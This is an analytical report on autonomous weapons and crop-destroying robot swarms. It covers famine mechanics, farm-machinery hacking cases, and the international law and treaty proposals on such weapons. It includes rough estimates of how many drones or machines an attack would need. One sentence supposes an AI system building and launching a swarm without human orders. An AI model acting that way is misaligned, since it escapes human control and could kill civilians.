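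Small robots would be harder to stop one by one, but an attack would need far more of them. The 20-gram robotic locust in the earlier energy budget could spend about 5 kJ a day on ground work. A windrower uses 15 kJ of fuel per square metre. If the robot needed as much energy per square metre, it would clear a third of a square metre a day, and clearing the country in 30 days would take 10 billion robots.

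A small robot would probably need much less energy, because it has no heavy vehicle to move and no diesel engine wasting most of its fuel as heat. If it needed 1 per cent as much, the job would take 100 million robots for the country, weighing 2,000 tonnes in total, and about 7 billion for the world. Nobody has built such a robot and measured how much it can cut, so the true number could lie well outside this range. At the rate Zelensky claims for Ukraine's drone industry, making even 100 million would take ten years.

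### Could someone hijack the machines farmers already own?

An attacker who took over existing farm machinery would not have to build new machines. Asaf Tzachor, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his colleagues warned in 2022 that companies were bringing AI into farming without asking what could go wrong. In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they described attackers corrupting the data that farm software relies on, or shutting down sprayers, drones and robotic harvesters. According to the University of Cambridge, they suggested that companies pay friendly hackers to find weaknesses during product development.

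By then criminals had attacked the food industry, though mostly its offices and factories. In 2021 the meat company JBS paid $11 million after an attack crippled plants that produce nearly a quarter of US beef. Other hackers demanded $5.9 million from an Iowa grain cooperative whose network manages the feeding of millions of animals. Tzachor counted some 50 attacks on food companies in two years, none catastrophic. He told D'Agostino (2022) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that farms might have escaped worse harm because they had "not yet delegated a great deal of autonomy to machines".

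His explanation is plausible, but it means that the record up to 2022 is weak evidence about farms that do rely on autonomous machines. In 2022 Russian troops stole farm machines worth almost $5 million from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, and later found that someone had locked them remotely. The incident showed that an outsider with the right access can stop modern farm machines from hundreds of kilometres away. However, stopping a machine is easier than driving it through a field, and manufacturers had built in a way to stop these machines remotely.

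That August a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed that he could take full control of the computer behind a John Deere tractor's display. He needed physical access to the circuit board, so his demonstration didn't establish that anyone could seize thousands of tractors over the internet. In a Swiss case the press reported in 2024, attackers locked a farmer out of the data from his milking robot, and a pregnant cow died because he didn't learn in time that she was ill.

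A solar storm in May 2024 showed how one fault can affect many machines. It disrupted satellite navigation, and farmers across the American Midwest had to stop planting because their tractors could no longer steer accurately. They lost hours or days at a busy time of year before resuming work. Nobody has reported an attack in which hijacked machines destroyed crops over a large area.

Fuel would limit such an attack. A windrower that clears 60 hectares a day burns about 250 litres of fuel daily, so a full tank would last one or two days. After that, somebody would have to refill it, and the owner of a hijacked machine would refuse. Most tractors still have a driver, who can switch the engine off.

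Shutting machines down avoids both problems, since a disabled harvester needs no fuel. If the shutdown lasted, some ripe grain would spoil in the field. Farmers could borrow older machines, and the smallholders who run most of the world's farms often have no networked machinery. Tzachor worried that smallholders would miss out on the benefits of farm AI, but going without it would also leave them less exposed to an attack.

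To look for such faults, Tzachor's team proposed "digital sandboxes", simulated farms where researchers and farmers test a system before it controls real machines. Harper Adams University in England has a similar test site, the Hands Free Hectare. Researchers can use a sandbox to see what happens when software fails, but not to predict how many attackers will try to make it fail.

### What governments achieved by spraying crops

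Two governments have run long campaigns to destroy crops from the air. The United States sprayed herbicides over South Vietnam between 1962 and 1971, mainly to strip forests of leaves but also to deny food to enemy fighters. By common estimates, the crop missions covered about 200,000 hectares, an average of around 22,000 a year, which is less than 1 per cent of South Vietnam's rice land.

In 1970 a scientific mission led by the biologist Matthew Meselson estimated that the spraying had destroyed enough food to feed about 600,000 people for a year. RAND researchers had concluded in 1967 that civilians bore nearly all of the loss, while enemy units found food elsewhere. South Vietnam as a whole made up its rice shortage with imports, mostly from the United States.

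The campaign is therefore evidence that a powerful state can destroy crops for years and still fail to starve a fighting force. The fighters could move or take a share of someone else's harvest. The campaign is also evidence that destroying crops harms farming families, who depend on one place for their food.

Colombia's campaign against coca, the plant used to make cocaine, was larger. Between 1994 and 2015 aircraft sprayed about 1.8 million hectares, counting a field again each time it was sprayed. In 2006, the peak year, they sprayed 172,000 hectares, yet UN surveyors found 78,000 hectares of coca at the end of the year. Growers replanted, moved to new areas or saved some of the plants.

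The economists Daniel Mejía, Pascual Restrepo and Sandra Rozo (2017) measured the effect of the spraying. For part of the period, Colombia did not spray within ten kilometres of its border with Ecuador, so they compared land just inside and just outside that zone. They found that spraying one more hectare reduced the area under coca by only 0.02 to 0.03 hectares. At that rate, permanently removing one hectare of coca would require spraying 33 to 50 hectares.

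Coca growers may have replanted more readily than food growers could. They earned more from their crop, and the government wasn't trying to starve them. A family that has eaten its seed grain can't sow again without help. Still, the Colombian result suggests that the machine-days in the table may understate the work, because people replant cleared fields. If an attacker had to clear every field in the country five times, the job would take 850,000 machine-days instead of 170,000.

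### How does a lost harvest become a famine?

Stored grain, imports, other foods and aid can keep people fed after their crops are destroyed. Famine sets in when all of these fail for the same people.

World cereal stocks are at a record level. FAO expects countries to hold 979.9 million tonnes at the end of the current season, the Russian news agency Prime (2026) reported on 4 December. FAO forecasts that the world will use 2,974 million tonnes this season, so the stocks would last about 120 days at that rate. In an emergency they would last longer. If everyone lived on cereals alone, at 0.6 kilograms a day, 8 billion people would eat 4.8 million tonnes a day, and the stocks would feed them for almost seven months.

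These are averages, and grain in one country doesn't feed people in another unless someone sells and ships it. China holds roughly half of the world's cereal stocks by most estimates. Wheat is piling up in Russia and Ukraine partly because they can't export it normally, according to FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026). That wheat counts toward the world total even though many of the people who would buy it can't get it.

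Grain fed to animals is a second reserve. The FAO forecast that the world would use 1,574 million tonnes of coarse grains, such as maize and barley, in 2025/26, with 927 million fed to animals and 234 million eaten by people. If farmers stopped feeding coarse grains to animals, the world could lose 927 million tonnes, almost a third of its cereal harvest, and people would still have as much grain to eat as they do now.

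If people ate the grain now fed to livestock, they would lose much of the meat, milk and eggs it produces, although slaughtering the animals would provide extra meat for a while. Governments would also have to persuade or force farmers to sell the grain to people who may have less money than the livestock industry. Rationing could get it to them within one country, but no authority can ration grain for the whole world.

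When crops are scarce, prices usually rise until poorer people buy less. In 2013 the economists Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated that American biofuel rules, which diverted about 5 per cent of the calories in the world's main crops, raised the prices of those crops by about 30 per cent. A rise of that size would hardly affect richer families, but a family that spent 60 per cent of its income on these staples would need 78 per cent to buy the same amount.

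Governments can make a price rise much worse. In 2007 and 2008 several exporting countries restricted sales of rice to protect their own consumers, and importers rushed to buy what was left. The world price roughly tripled in about six months, even though the rice crop had suffered no large failure. Machines that destroyed a few per cent of the world's grain could therefore do much of their harm by leading governments whose own crops were undamaged to restrict exports or rush to buy grain.

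The economist Amartya Sen gave the classic account of why famine does not depend on food supply alone. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that people starve when they lose the means to obtain food, whether by growing, buying or receiving it. His main example was Bengal in 1943, where he estimated that the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. Around three million people died, many of them labourers whose wages had fallen far behind the price of rice.

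Other historians think Sen underestimated how much food Bengal had lost, but neither side claims that the harvest alone decided who died. If robots destroyed farmers' crops, the farmers would lose both food and income, so they might be unable to buy grain even if the price did not rise. The Ethiopian households that needed aid in 2020 were in the same position, when the country had lost about 1 per cent of its harvest.

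FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero Cullen, called cereal markets "highly vulnerable to further shocks" in December 2026, despite the record stocks. He pointed to the high cost of fertiliser and fuel, which may lead farmers to plant less next year. An attack would do more harm after a few poor harvests than now.

### What if the losses were much larger?

Food stocks can cover one bad year more easily than several. Researchers have studied multi-year losses mostly by modelling nuclear war, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the land for years. Their results partly apply to crop losses caused by machines, because who eats after a harvest fails is much the same question in both cases.

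Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) modelled a limited war between India and Pakistan and found that the world could lose about 12 per cent of its main crops in one year, four times the largest loss on record. Reserves and trade would absorb most of the shock in the first year. By the fifth year, the supply of maize and wheat would have fallen by more than 20 per cent in 71 countries, where 1.3 billion people live.

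Twelve per cent of the world's cereal land is about 88 million hectares. By the earlier calculation, clearing it would take around 49,000 windrowers working for a month, and they would have to do it again every year. Soot spreads to every country through the air, but machines would need roads, fuel and a way into each country. The attack would have to continue for years on several continents, against governments that knew it was coming.

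A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would be far worse. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that it could starve more than five billion people, using a model that assumes countries stop trading food. Later work by Morgan Rivers and colleagues (2024) suggests that people could avoid much of this famine if they kept trading and changed what they produced.

Part of that change would come from resilient foods, which people can produce when normal farming fails. Examples include seaweed, sugar made from wood and other plant fibres, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Florian Ulrich Jehn and colleagues (2024) calculated that seaweed farms could supply a substantial share of the world's food within 9 to 14 months. Nobody has expanded production of any of these foods nearly that fast, and several of the researchers belong to an organisation founded to promote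 resilient foods.

Many resilient foods would be easier to produce after a machine attack than after a nuclear war. The sun would still shine, so farmers could sow new fields, and factories would have normal supplies of power and materials. An attacker might send machines against the new food sources too, but a food factory is easier to guard than a wheat field because it is fenced, walled and much smaller. The difficulty is that grain stocks would have to last through the first year, before the factories and seaweed farms exist.

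### A country that can import and one that can't

A simple example shows why trade matters. Suppose a country grows 10 million tonnes of cereals a year and imports another 2 million. People eat 8 million tonnes and animals eat 4 million. The country has 2 million tonnes in storage. Machines then destroy 30 per cent of every harvest, leaving 7 million tonnes a year.

If its ports are open, the country can replace the loss by importing another 3 million tonnes of cereals. That is about 0.6 per cent of what countries trade in a year, and would cost $750 million at $250 a tonne. The government might have to borrow, and farmers would need help to replace their lost income, but nobody would have to starve.

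A blockade that stops all imports gives a different result, even if the government gives people all the grain that animals used to eat and shares it out perfectly.

| Year | Harvest left | Grain from storage | Available to eat | People need | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 million tonnes | 2 million | 9 million | 8 million | 1 million left |
| 2 | 7 million tonnes | 1 million | 8 million | 8 million | Nothing left |
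| 3 | 7 million tonnes | None | 7 million | 8 million | 1 million short |

The country runs short in the third year, when it lacks an eighth of the grain its people need. If machines destroyed half of each harvest instead of 30 per cent, the same shortfall would come in the first year. The table leaves out seed, spoilage and hoarding, all of which would bring hunger sooner.

In 2020, locusts struck both the peaceful regions of Ethiopia and Tigray, where war broke out that November. In most of the country, farmers who had lost crops could buy food or receive aid, but in Tigray, fighting and restrictions on movement kept out most supplies. By June 2021, some 350,000 people there faced catastrophic hunger, according to the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the system that the UN and aid agencies use to identify famine. Locusts contributed to the crop losses, but the war was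 the main reason people could not replace the lost food.

The IPC confirmed a famine in Gaza in August 2025. A few weeks earlier, FAO and the UN's satellite centre had found that only 1.5 per cent of the territory's cropland was both undamaged and accessible to farmers. But Gaza had long imported most of its staple food, so the limits on deliveries mattered more than the ruined fields. More food came in after a ceasefire that October. By December the IPC no longer found famine anywhere in Gaza, although the fields had not recovered and many people were still severely hungry.

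Crop-destroying machines would therefore be most dangerous if used by an army that could also keep food out. Such an army already has older ways to ruin fields, and the law forbids it to use starvation as a method of war by any means. Machines could add persistence by returning to the same fields every season without soldiers to guard them.

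## Which existing laws would such machines break?

Anyone who sent a swarm to kill people indiscriminately, or to starve them by destroying their crops, would break the law of war. But hardly any treaty stops a state from building or owning such machines, and some important military powers have not joined the treaties that matter most.

### A swarm that kills whoever it finds

The main treaty is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Protocol I, which more than 170 states have joined. It long predates autonomous drones, but its rules apply to attacks with any weapon.

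The most basic rule is distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A commander who sends a swarm to kill civilians, or everyone in a town, breaks this rule however good the swarm's sensors are. So does one who doesn't care whom the swarm kills, because Article 51 of Additional Protocol I also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that aren't aimed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that can't be aimed at one, and attacks whose effects can't be limited as the law requires.

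It is harder to show that the weapon itself is illegal. If a drone can recognise a person but not a uniform, nobody could aim it at soldiers alone in a town. On a stretch of the front that all civilians have left, its owner could argue that everyone it finds is a soldier. Even there, Protocol I protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the drone would attack them too. The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and there is doubt about every target if the drone's software has only the category "person".

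The proportionality rule prohibits an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The Protocol sets no ratio. Killing two passers-by might be lawful in an attack on an army headquarters but not in an attack on one parked truck. Software could estimate how many people are near the truck, but the truck's military value depends on the state of the battle, which may have changed since the drone took off.

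Article 57 also requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Nobody can call off an attack by a drone without an antenna, such as the later versions of Russia's V2U.

On a lenient reading, the duty to cancel an attack applies only when somebody notices the mistake in time. On a stricter reading, a commander who chooses a drone nobody can recall has already failed to take a feasible precaution. The stricter reading protects civilians better, but a commander facing heavy jamming could reply that no radio link would have survived.

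### What a weapons review would catch

Article 36 requires states to check, while they are developing or buying a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". It is the only rule in the Protocol that directly concerns machines nobody has used yet.

Legal reviews of new weapons are a weak control. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results, and only a minority of states are known to hold such reviews regularly. A reviewer would probably find a drone that recognises only people illegal in towns and arguably legal elsewhere, and the state could then keep it and write instructions for its use. A robotic locust might also pass, because an army could say it needed the machines to clear plants from around a base. A software update could also change a weapon after its review, so a drone that could recognise only tanks when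 it was reviewed might recognise people a month later.

Machines that multiplied in the open would be the hardest to justify under existing law, because their owner would have to explain how to limit the effects of a weapon that keeps copying itself. Without a reliable way to stop the copying, any use near civilians would probably count as indiscriminate.

### Machines that destroy crops

Article 54 of Protocol I bans starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also prohibits acts that "attack, destroy, remove or render useless" the things civilians need to survive, including crops, livestock, farmland and irrigation works. The verbs after "attack" matter because the Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, and a lawyer might argue that a robot cutting wheat commits none. The robot would still be destroying the wheat. A hacker who shut down a region's irrigation in a dry summer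 would render it useless without damaging anything.

The rule on crops applies if the attacker's purpose is to deny people the food, whether to starve them or to make them move away. An army that cuts down a maize field because snipers are hiding in it has a different purpose, so only the general rules on military targets and civilian harm would apply. The owner of a robotic swarm could use the same excuse for destroying one field, but not credibly for destroying ten million hectares.

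Article 54 has three exceptions:

- **Food for soldiers.** An army may destroy food that feeds only the enemy's armed forces.
- **Direct military support.** It may destroy crops that directly support military action in some other way, but not if civilians could then be expected to starve or have to leave.
- **Defence against invasion.** A state may destroy crops on its own territory, in areas it still controls, if military necessity demands it.

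The exception for soldiers' food applies only if the food is for soldiers alone. Protocol I did not exist when American aircraft sprayed crops in South Vietnam, but a similar campaign would now fail this test because the crops also fed civilians. Better cameras wouldn't help a robotic locust comply, since a wheat field looks the same no matter who will eat the harvest.

The exception for invaded states is less restrictive. A government could lawfully send robots to ruin its own farmland ahead of an advancing army. The general ban on starving civilians as a method of warfare would still apply, but the specific protection against hunger that Article 54 attaches to the exception for military support would not.

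The 1980 Protocol III to the CCW also protects plants by banning attacks with incendiary weapons on forests and other plant cover, unless the plants hide troops or are military objectives themselves. Incendiary weapons are those designed mainly to start fires or burn people, so the ban would not cover machines that cut or strip crops.

In Resolution 2417, adopted unanimously in 2018, the UN Security Council condemned the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare. The Council stressed that warring parties must take care to spare farms, mills, markets and food stores, and asked the Secretary-General to report quickly when a conflict threatens to cause famine. It also recalled that it can impose sanctions on people who obstruct aid. But the resolution created no new crime, and any of the five permanent members could veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

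### Starvation as a war crime

States answer for breaches of Protocol I, while the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. The Statute has always made it a war crime to starve civilians deliberately in a war between states. It originally left out civil wars, "for reasons that seem to be largely accidental", according to Opinio Juris' *The Rome Statute’s Flawed Amendment Regime* (2019). Members amended the Statute to cover them in December 2019.

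*ICC-ASP/18/Res.5*, a resolution of the ICC Assembly of States Parties, sets out what a prosecutor would have to prove to convict someone of the war crime of starvation in a civil war. The accused must have deprived civilians of objects indispensable to their survival, intended to starve them as a method of warfare, and known the facts that made the situation an armed conflict. Since no one has to die, a commander could commit the crime by sending machines to destroy civilians' crops, even if food aid arrived in time.

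Intent would be the hard part to prove. A commander could say that nobody meant to starve anyone if the machines had strayed from a military zone into farmland, but would struggle to deny intent after sending them back to the same fields every season while blocking food imports.

The amendment also covers few countries. It first took effect in October 2021, for New Zealand, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2019). The Swedish legal database lagen.nu, in *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2019), lists 25 parties, about a fifth of the court's members. If a member has not accepted the amendment, the court can't use it to try that member's nationals or crimes committed on its territory.

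The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), but their nationals can still face charges there for crimes committed on a member's territory. In November 2024 the ICC issued its first public warrants for the war crime of starvation, against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. The court claims jurisdiction because Palestine is a member. Israel rejects the charges and the court's authority.

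In peacetime, prosecutors could charge extermination, a crime against humanity that includes depriving people of food to destroy part of a population. They would have to show that the act was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that followed the policy of a state or organisation.

### Would the environmental treaties cover robotic locusts?

Protocol I bans methods of warfare that are meant or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". All three conditions must hold, and the negotiators understood "long-term" to mean a decade or more. Robots that cut one year's wheat would fall far short of that threshold, but machines that consumed forests and soil to copy themselves could easily exceed it.

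The 1976 environmental modification convention, or ENMOD, has a lower threshold. Its parties, which number just under 80 and include the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine, promise not to use environmental modification techniques as weapons against one another.

| | Protocol I | ENMOD |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Widespread, long-term and severe | Widespread, long-lasting or severe |
| Time | A decade or more | Several months, or about a season |
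| Area | No agreed figure | Several hundred square kilometres |
| Damage | Intended or expected is enough | Must happen, through a deliberate change to the environment |
| Protected | The natural environment anywhere in the war | Other parties to the treaty |

Crop-destroying machines could meet ENMOD's threshold quickly. By the earlier estimate, 28 large mowing machines could clear a district's 50,000 hectares (500 square kilometres) of cereals in a month. Some governments have tried to remove the threshold, but they never reached consensus, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

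The main difficulty is how the treaty defines a technique. A technique must change the Earth "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes", according to the treaty text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. Many lawyers take this to mean turning nature into a weapon, for example by causing an earthquake or steering a storm. The ICRC's *The ENMOD Convention* (2026) lists hurricanes and tidal waves among the possible results, but also "an upset in the ecological balance of a region", which doesn't require futuristic technology.

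At a 1992 review conference, states agreed that using herbicides as a weapon breaks ENMOD if it upsets a region's ecological balance and so causes damage above the treaty's threshold. They did not agree on whether other simple methods count. In *A Sleeping Giant?*, the lawyer Joanna Jarose argues for reading the treaty broadly. During the negotiations, the American delegate distinguished deliberate changes to the environment from the side effects of ordinary weapons, such as bomb craters. If the test is intent, a machine used deliberately to destroy plants could count as much as a chemical used that way.

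But that argument works better for wild plants than for wheat. The same delegate described ecological balance as the balance between a region's species. A wheat field contains mostly one species, which farmers plant and cut every year. Robots that cut it a few weeks early would ruin the harvest without necessarily changing the region's ecology. ENMOD would more plausibly apply if they also stripped pastures and woodland, or kept fields bare until the soil eroded. It would almost certainly apply if a member state deliberately released machines that multiplied by consuming living things in another member's territory.

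ENMOD bans only the hostile use of environmental modification techniques, so states may still develop them. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where an accused permanent member could veto any action.

### Why the biological and chemical bans don't apply

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are much stricter, because they forbid states to make or keep the weapons as well as to use them. They define these weapons by how they do harm. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers living agents and toxins, and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Amendments to the Rome Statute* explains that a 2017 change to the statute uses similar terms. A robot that cuts plants with a blade contains no agent or toxin, so it appears to fall outside these definitions.

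The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 concerns chemicals that harm people or animals through their action on life processes. A purely mechanical machine doesn't need any such action to do harm.

Machines built from living cells would be harder to classify. Xenobots, which are made of frog cells, are biological in the ordinary sense. A weapon made from living cells might come under the Biological Weapons Convention, while a metal robot that did the same damage would not.

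### Is a swarm a weapon of mass destruction?

In 1948 a UN commission tried to define weapons of mass destruction in a way that would also cover future inventions. Its definition, quoted in UNODA's *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), lists "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to those of the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons.

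A swarm of 125,000 drones could kill 100,000 people, roughly as many as the atomic bomb killed at Hiroshima, if four in five drones each killed one person. But each drone would kill at most one person, so the swarm meets the definition only if the drones together count as one weapon.

The commission may not have meant to count weapons that way. It left incendiary bombs off its list, although it knew that about 300 American bombers had set fire to Tokyo in March 1945 and killed around 100,000 people in one night. An autonomous swarm wouldn't need a crew for every few bombs, but that doesn't matter under the definition, which depends on destructive effect. Kallenborn, who counts some swarms as weapons of mass destruction, criticises the definition for setting no clear minimum, since chemical and biological weapons include poisons that assassins have used to kill one person.

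Robotic locusts would have fitted another proposed definition better. According to TIME's *Armaments*, Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, suggested to the same commission that the term should cover any invention that could do as much harm as an earthquake, flood, plague or famine. The definition the commission adopted doesn't mention famine, although destroying enough food might still count as a comparable effect.

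Calling a swarm a weapon of mass destruction would have less legal effect than the name suggests, because no treaty bans all such weapons. Kallenborn points to treaties that keep them off the seabed and the Moon, and the Outer Space Treaty also keeps them out of orbit, but storing a swarm in a warehouse would still be legal.

### Where the law runs out

The United States, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties to Protocol I. Customary law still binds them. It consists of the rules that states follow because they accept them as legally binding. Distinction and the ban on starving civilians are widely accepted as customary. The Protocol's environmental rules are more disputed, and the United States and Israel reject the claim that these rules bind all states.

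Protocol I mainly covers wars between states. In civil wars, Protocol II also bans starving civilians and destroying their crops for that purpose, and customary law binds armed groups as well as governments. A terrorist cell that attacked in peacetime would break ordinary criminal laws, such as those against murder and sabotage. Since 2004 the Security Council has required every state to stop such groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it has no equivalent rule for autonomous drones.

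The largest gap in the law is that it lets states possess such machines. A state could build a million hunter-killers or robotic locusts, complete its own legal review and store the machines without breaking any of these treaties. Only using them would break the law, and by then the harm might be impossible to stop. Campaigners for a new treaty want limits that apply before the machines are used.

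Responsibility is easiest to establish when a person chose the time and place of an attack. The Russian operators who picked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target area can't avoid scrutiny just because software picked the exact point to hit. Under Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, including launching drones.

Convicting a person is harder because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A commander who launches a swarm over a town, knowing that it can't recognise civilians, probably meets that requirement. The earlier example of 10,000 drones with a 1 per cent error rate is less clear. About 100 wrongful attacks are almost certain, but nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. A court would have to decide whether launching the drones was a crime or an accepted risk of war. Even if it acquitted the commander, the state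 might owe compensation.

Self-replication would further weaken the link between a killing and the person responsible. Whoever released the first machine might be dead or unknown by the time a much later copy killed somebody. If an AI system built and launched a swarm without human orders, a court could look for people who had been reckless in making or supervising the system, but it couldn't try the AI. The ICC has jurisdiction only over human beings.

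## What new limits on autonomous weapons are proposed?

Most of the proposed rules would restrict what autonomous weapons may target or how armies may use them, and only a few would limit how many a state can own. A state can legally build and store a million hunter-killers. Under most of these proposals, an army could still keep millions of permitted drones and turn them into hunter-killers by changing their software. In November 2026 the members of the CCW agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, but they did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

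### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, states would agree on limits to the types of target and to the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would matter most for machines that learn during an attack or multiply in the open. It would add less against a simple hunter-killer drone that attacks everyone it detects. Such a drone is quite predictable, and using it in a town is already illegal because its effects can't be limited to soldiers.

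The ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further than existing law because it would cover developing them as well as using them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police would adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

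Its proposed wording covers any weapon whose "target profile" represents a person. A drone that targets cars would not be covered, even though it kills the people inside. The ICRC would close this gap by allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during that trip, but it could be full of civilians again by the time a drone finds it. Earlier drafts of the CCW text included this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

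The ICRC's limits on area and duration would have to be applied together. A drone flying at 20 metres per second can travel 12 kilometres in ten minutes, so a ten-minute limit alone would let it search anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres, enough to hold a large city. That limit would also barely restrict small battery drones, which have to land after about ten minutes anyway.

Of the limits the ICRC proposes, the one on scale of use comes closest to a limit on numbers, but it would not restrict how many weapons an army owns. If a treaty allowed at most 100 autonomous drones per attack, an army with 100,000 drones could still carry out 1,000 attacks on the same day. To prevent mass killing, the limit would have to cover all attacks over a period of time.

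### Limits on small weapons and swarms

Jürgen Altmann and Dieter Suter, physicists at the Technical University of Dortmund, have proposed limits on small armed aircraft. Limits based on size are easier to verify than a ban on autonomy, because an inspector can measure a drone but can't see what its software will do. Size limits would also reduce the number of drones that an army could convert into hunter-killers.

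However, small armed drones are among the weapons armies now want most, and neither Ukraine nor Russia is likely to give them up while at war. Anyone could also arm a civilian drone, so a size limit would work better against armies than against terrorists.

In 2019 Stuart Russell and Paul Scharre, who had argued over *Slaughterbots*, and five other researchers published a compromise in IEEE Spectrum. They suggested a renewable five-year moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people on foot. States could exempt some systems, such as supervised defences at fixed sites, or weapons that carry more than a set weight of explosive and aim at rifles and other hand-held arms.

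The minimum weight is meant to rule out weapons small and cheap enough to release by the hundred thousand, even though a larger charge kills more people. At an 80 per cent success rate, killing 100,000 people would take 125,000 drones. With 1-kilogram charges, they would carry 125 tonnes of explosive in total, compared with 1.25 tonnes for 10-gram charges. A state at war could easily supply either amount, but a terrorist group would struggle to obtain and hide 125 tonnes.

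Kallenborn has argued for banning only the autonomous weapons he considers most dangerous, including armed swarms. A ban on swarms alone would be easy to evade, because an army could release the same drones with each following its own program.

### Export controls and self-deactivation

Export controls could slow the spread of autonomous weapons, but existing ones have gaps for small drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries, deals mainly with missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar agreement on arms and sensitive technology, covers drones specially designed for military use, but covers civilian drones only if they can fly for about half an hour or more.

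Parts are harder to control than finished drones, because the same motor or computer can go into a toy, a farm machine or a weapon. Russia's V2U drone carries an American computer module despite American sanctions. Even a small leak of finished drones would matter, because 1 per cent of the 10 million that Ukraine says it makes each year would put 100,000 a year on the black market.

Export controls do nothing about states that make their own drones. They would be more useful against small groups, which would have to buy theirs.

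A self-deactivation rule would require a machine to switch itself off after a set time. The CCW already has such a rule for anti-personnel landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and each mine needs a backup that disables it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

Under that standard, up to 1,000 of every million machines could still work after four months. The rule would help greatly against solar-powered robotic locusts that could otherwise return every season. It would help much less against flying hunter-killers, which could kill most of their victims within minutes of release. The owner could also remove the timer, so the rule would mainly protect people from lost or abandoned machines.

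### Why some governments object

Russia opposes new limits because it considers existing law sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how people should control its weapons, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians.

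Russia is right that the law of war applies to these weapons, but that law does little to stop states from owning them. The claim that these weapons reduce harm may be true but is unproven. The ICRC replies that recent high-technology wars have brought widespread devastation, not better protection for civilians. But people chose most of the targets in those wars, so the wars are weak evidence of what autonomous weapons would do.

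The military argument is more serious, because a country that gave up autonomous drones might lose to one that kept them. India told the same meeting that states face different security situations, and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hold back peaceful research.

Yet Ukraine, which needs these weapons as much as any country, supported a new protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua. The ICRC's plan may be easier for Ukraine to accept than a complete ban because it would still allow autonomous drones to attack tanks and radars, though not infantry.

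Governments also disagreed for years about what an autonomous weapon is. China suggested in 2022 that the unacceptable ones have five features, including killing indiscriminately, being impossible to switch off and learning to exceed human expectations. If a weapon had to have all five to be unacceptable, any weapon with an off switch would be acceptable, even one that finds and kills targets by itself.

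The CCW's expert group largely settled this question on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a description by consensus. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the test is what a system can do, not what its designers meant it for, according to a United Nations transcript. A state therefore couldn't avoid the rules by calling a weapon a surveillance drone.

The chair also distinguished between people choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and people giving the weapon a category, such as "tank", and letting it decide which tanks to attack. A weapon that picks its own targets within a category is still autonomous.

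Even so, people use the word in different ways. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that experts told the news agency DPA during the November conference that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, but the evidence about the V2U suggests otherwise.

Human control is the other disputed term. Turkey accepted the experts' report on the understanding that control doesn't mean constant, direct supervision of a weapon. It also insisted that the report creates no new legal duties and doesn't require states to share source code or training data, which inspectors might need.

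The United States welcomed the agreed description but asked for more time so that experts could work out in detail how the law of war applies and when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. These are real gaps, and France, which would accept treaty negotiations, also mentioned the review of modified weapons. Austria replied that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Austria has the stronger case, because the talks have lasted more than a decade and negotiators could settle such details while drafting a treaty.

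### The long road to Geneva

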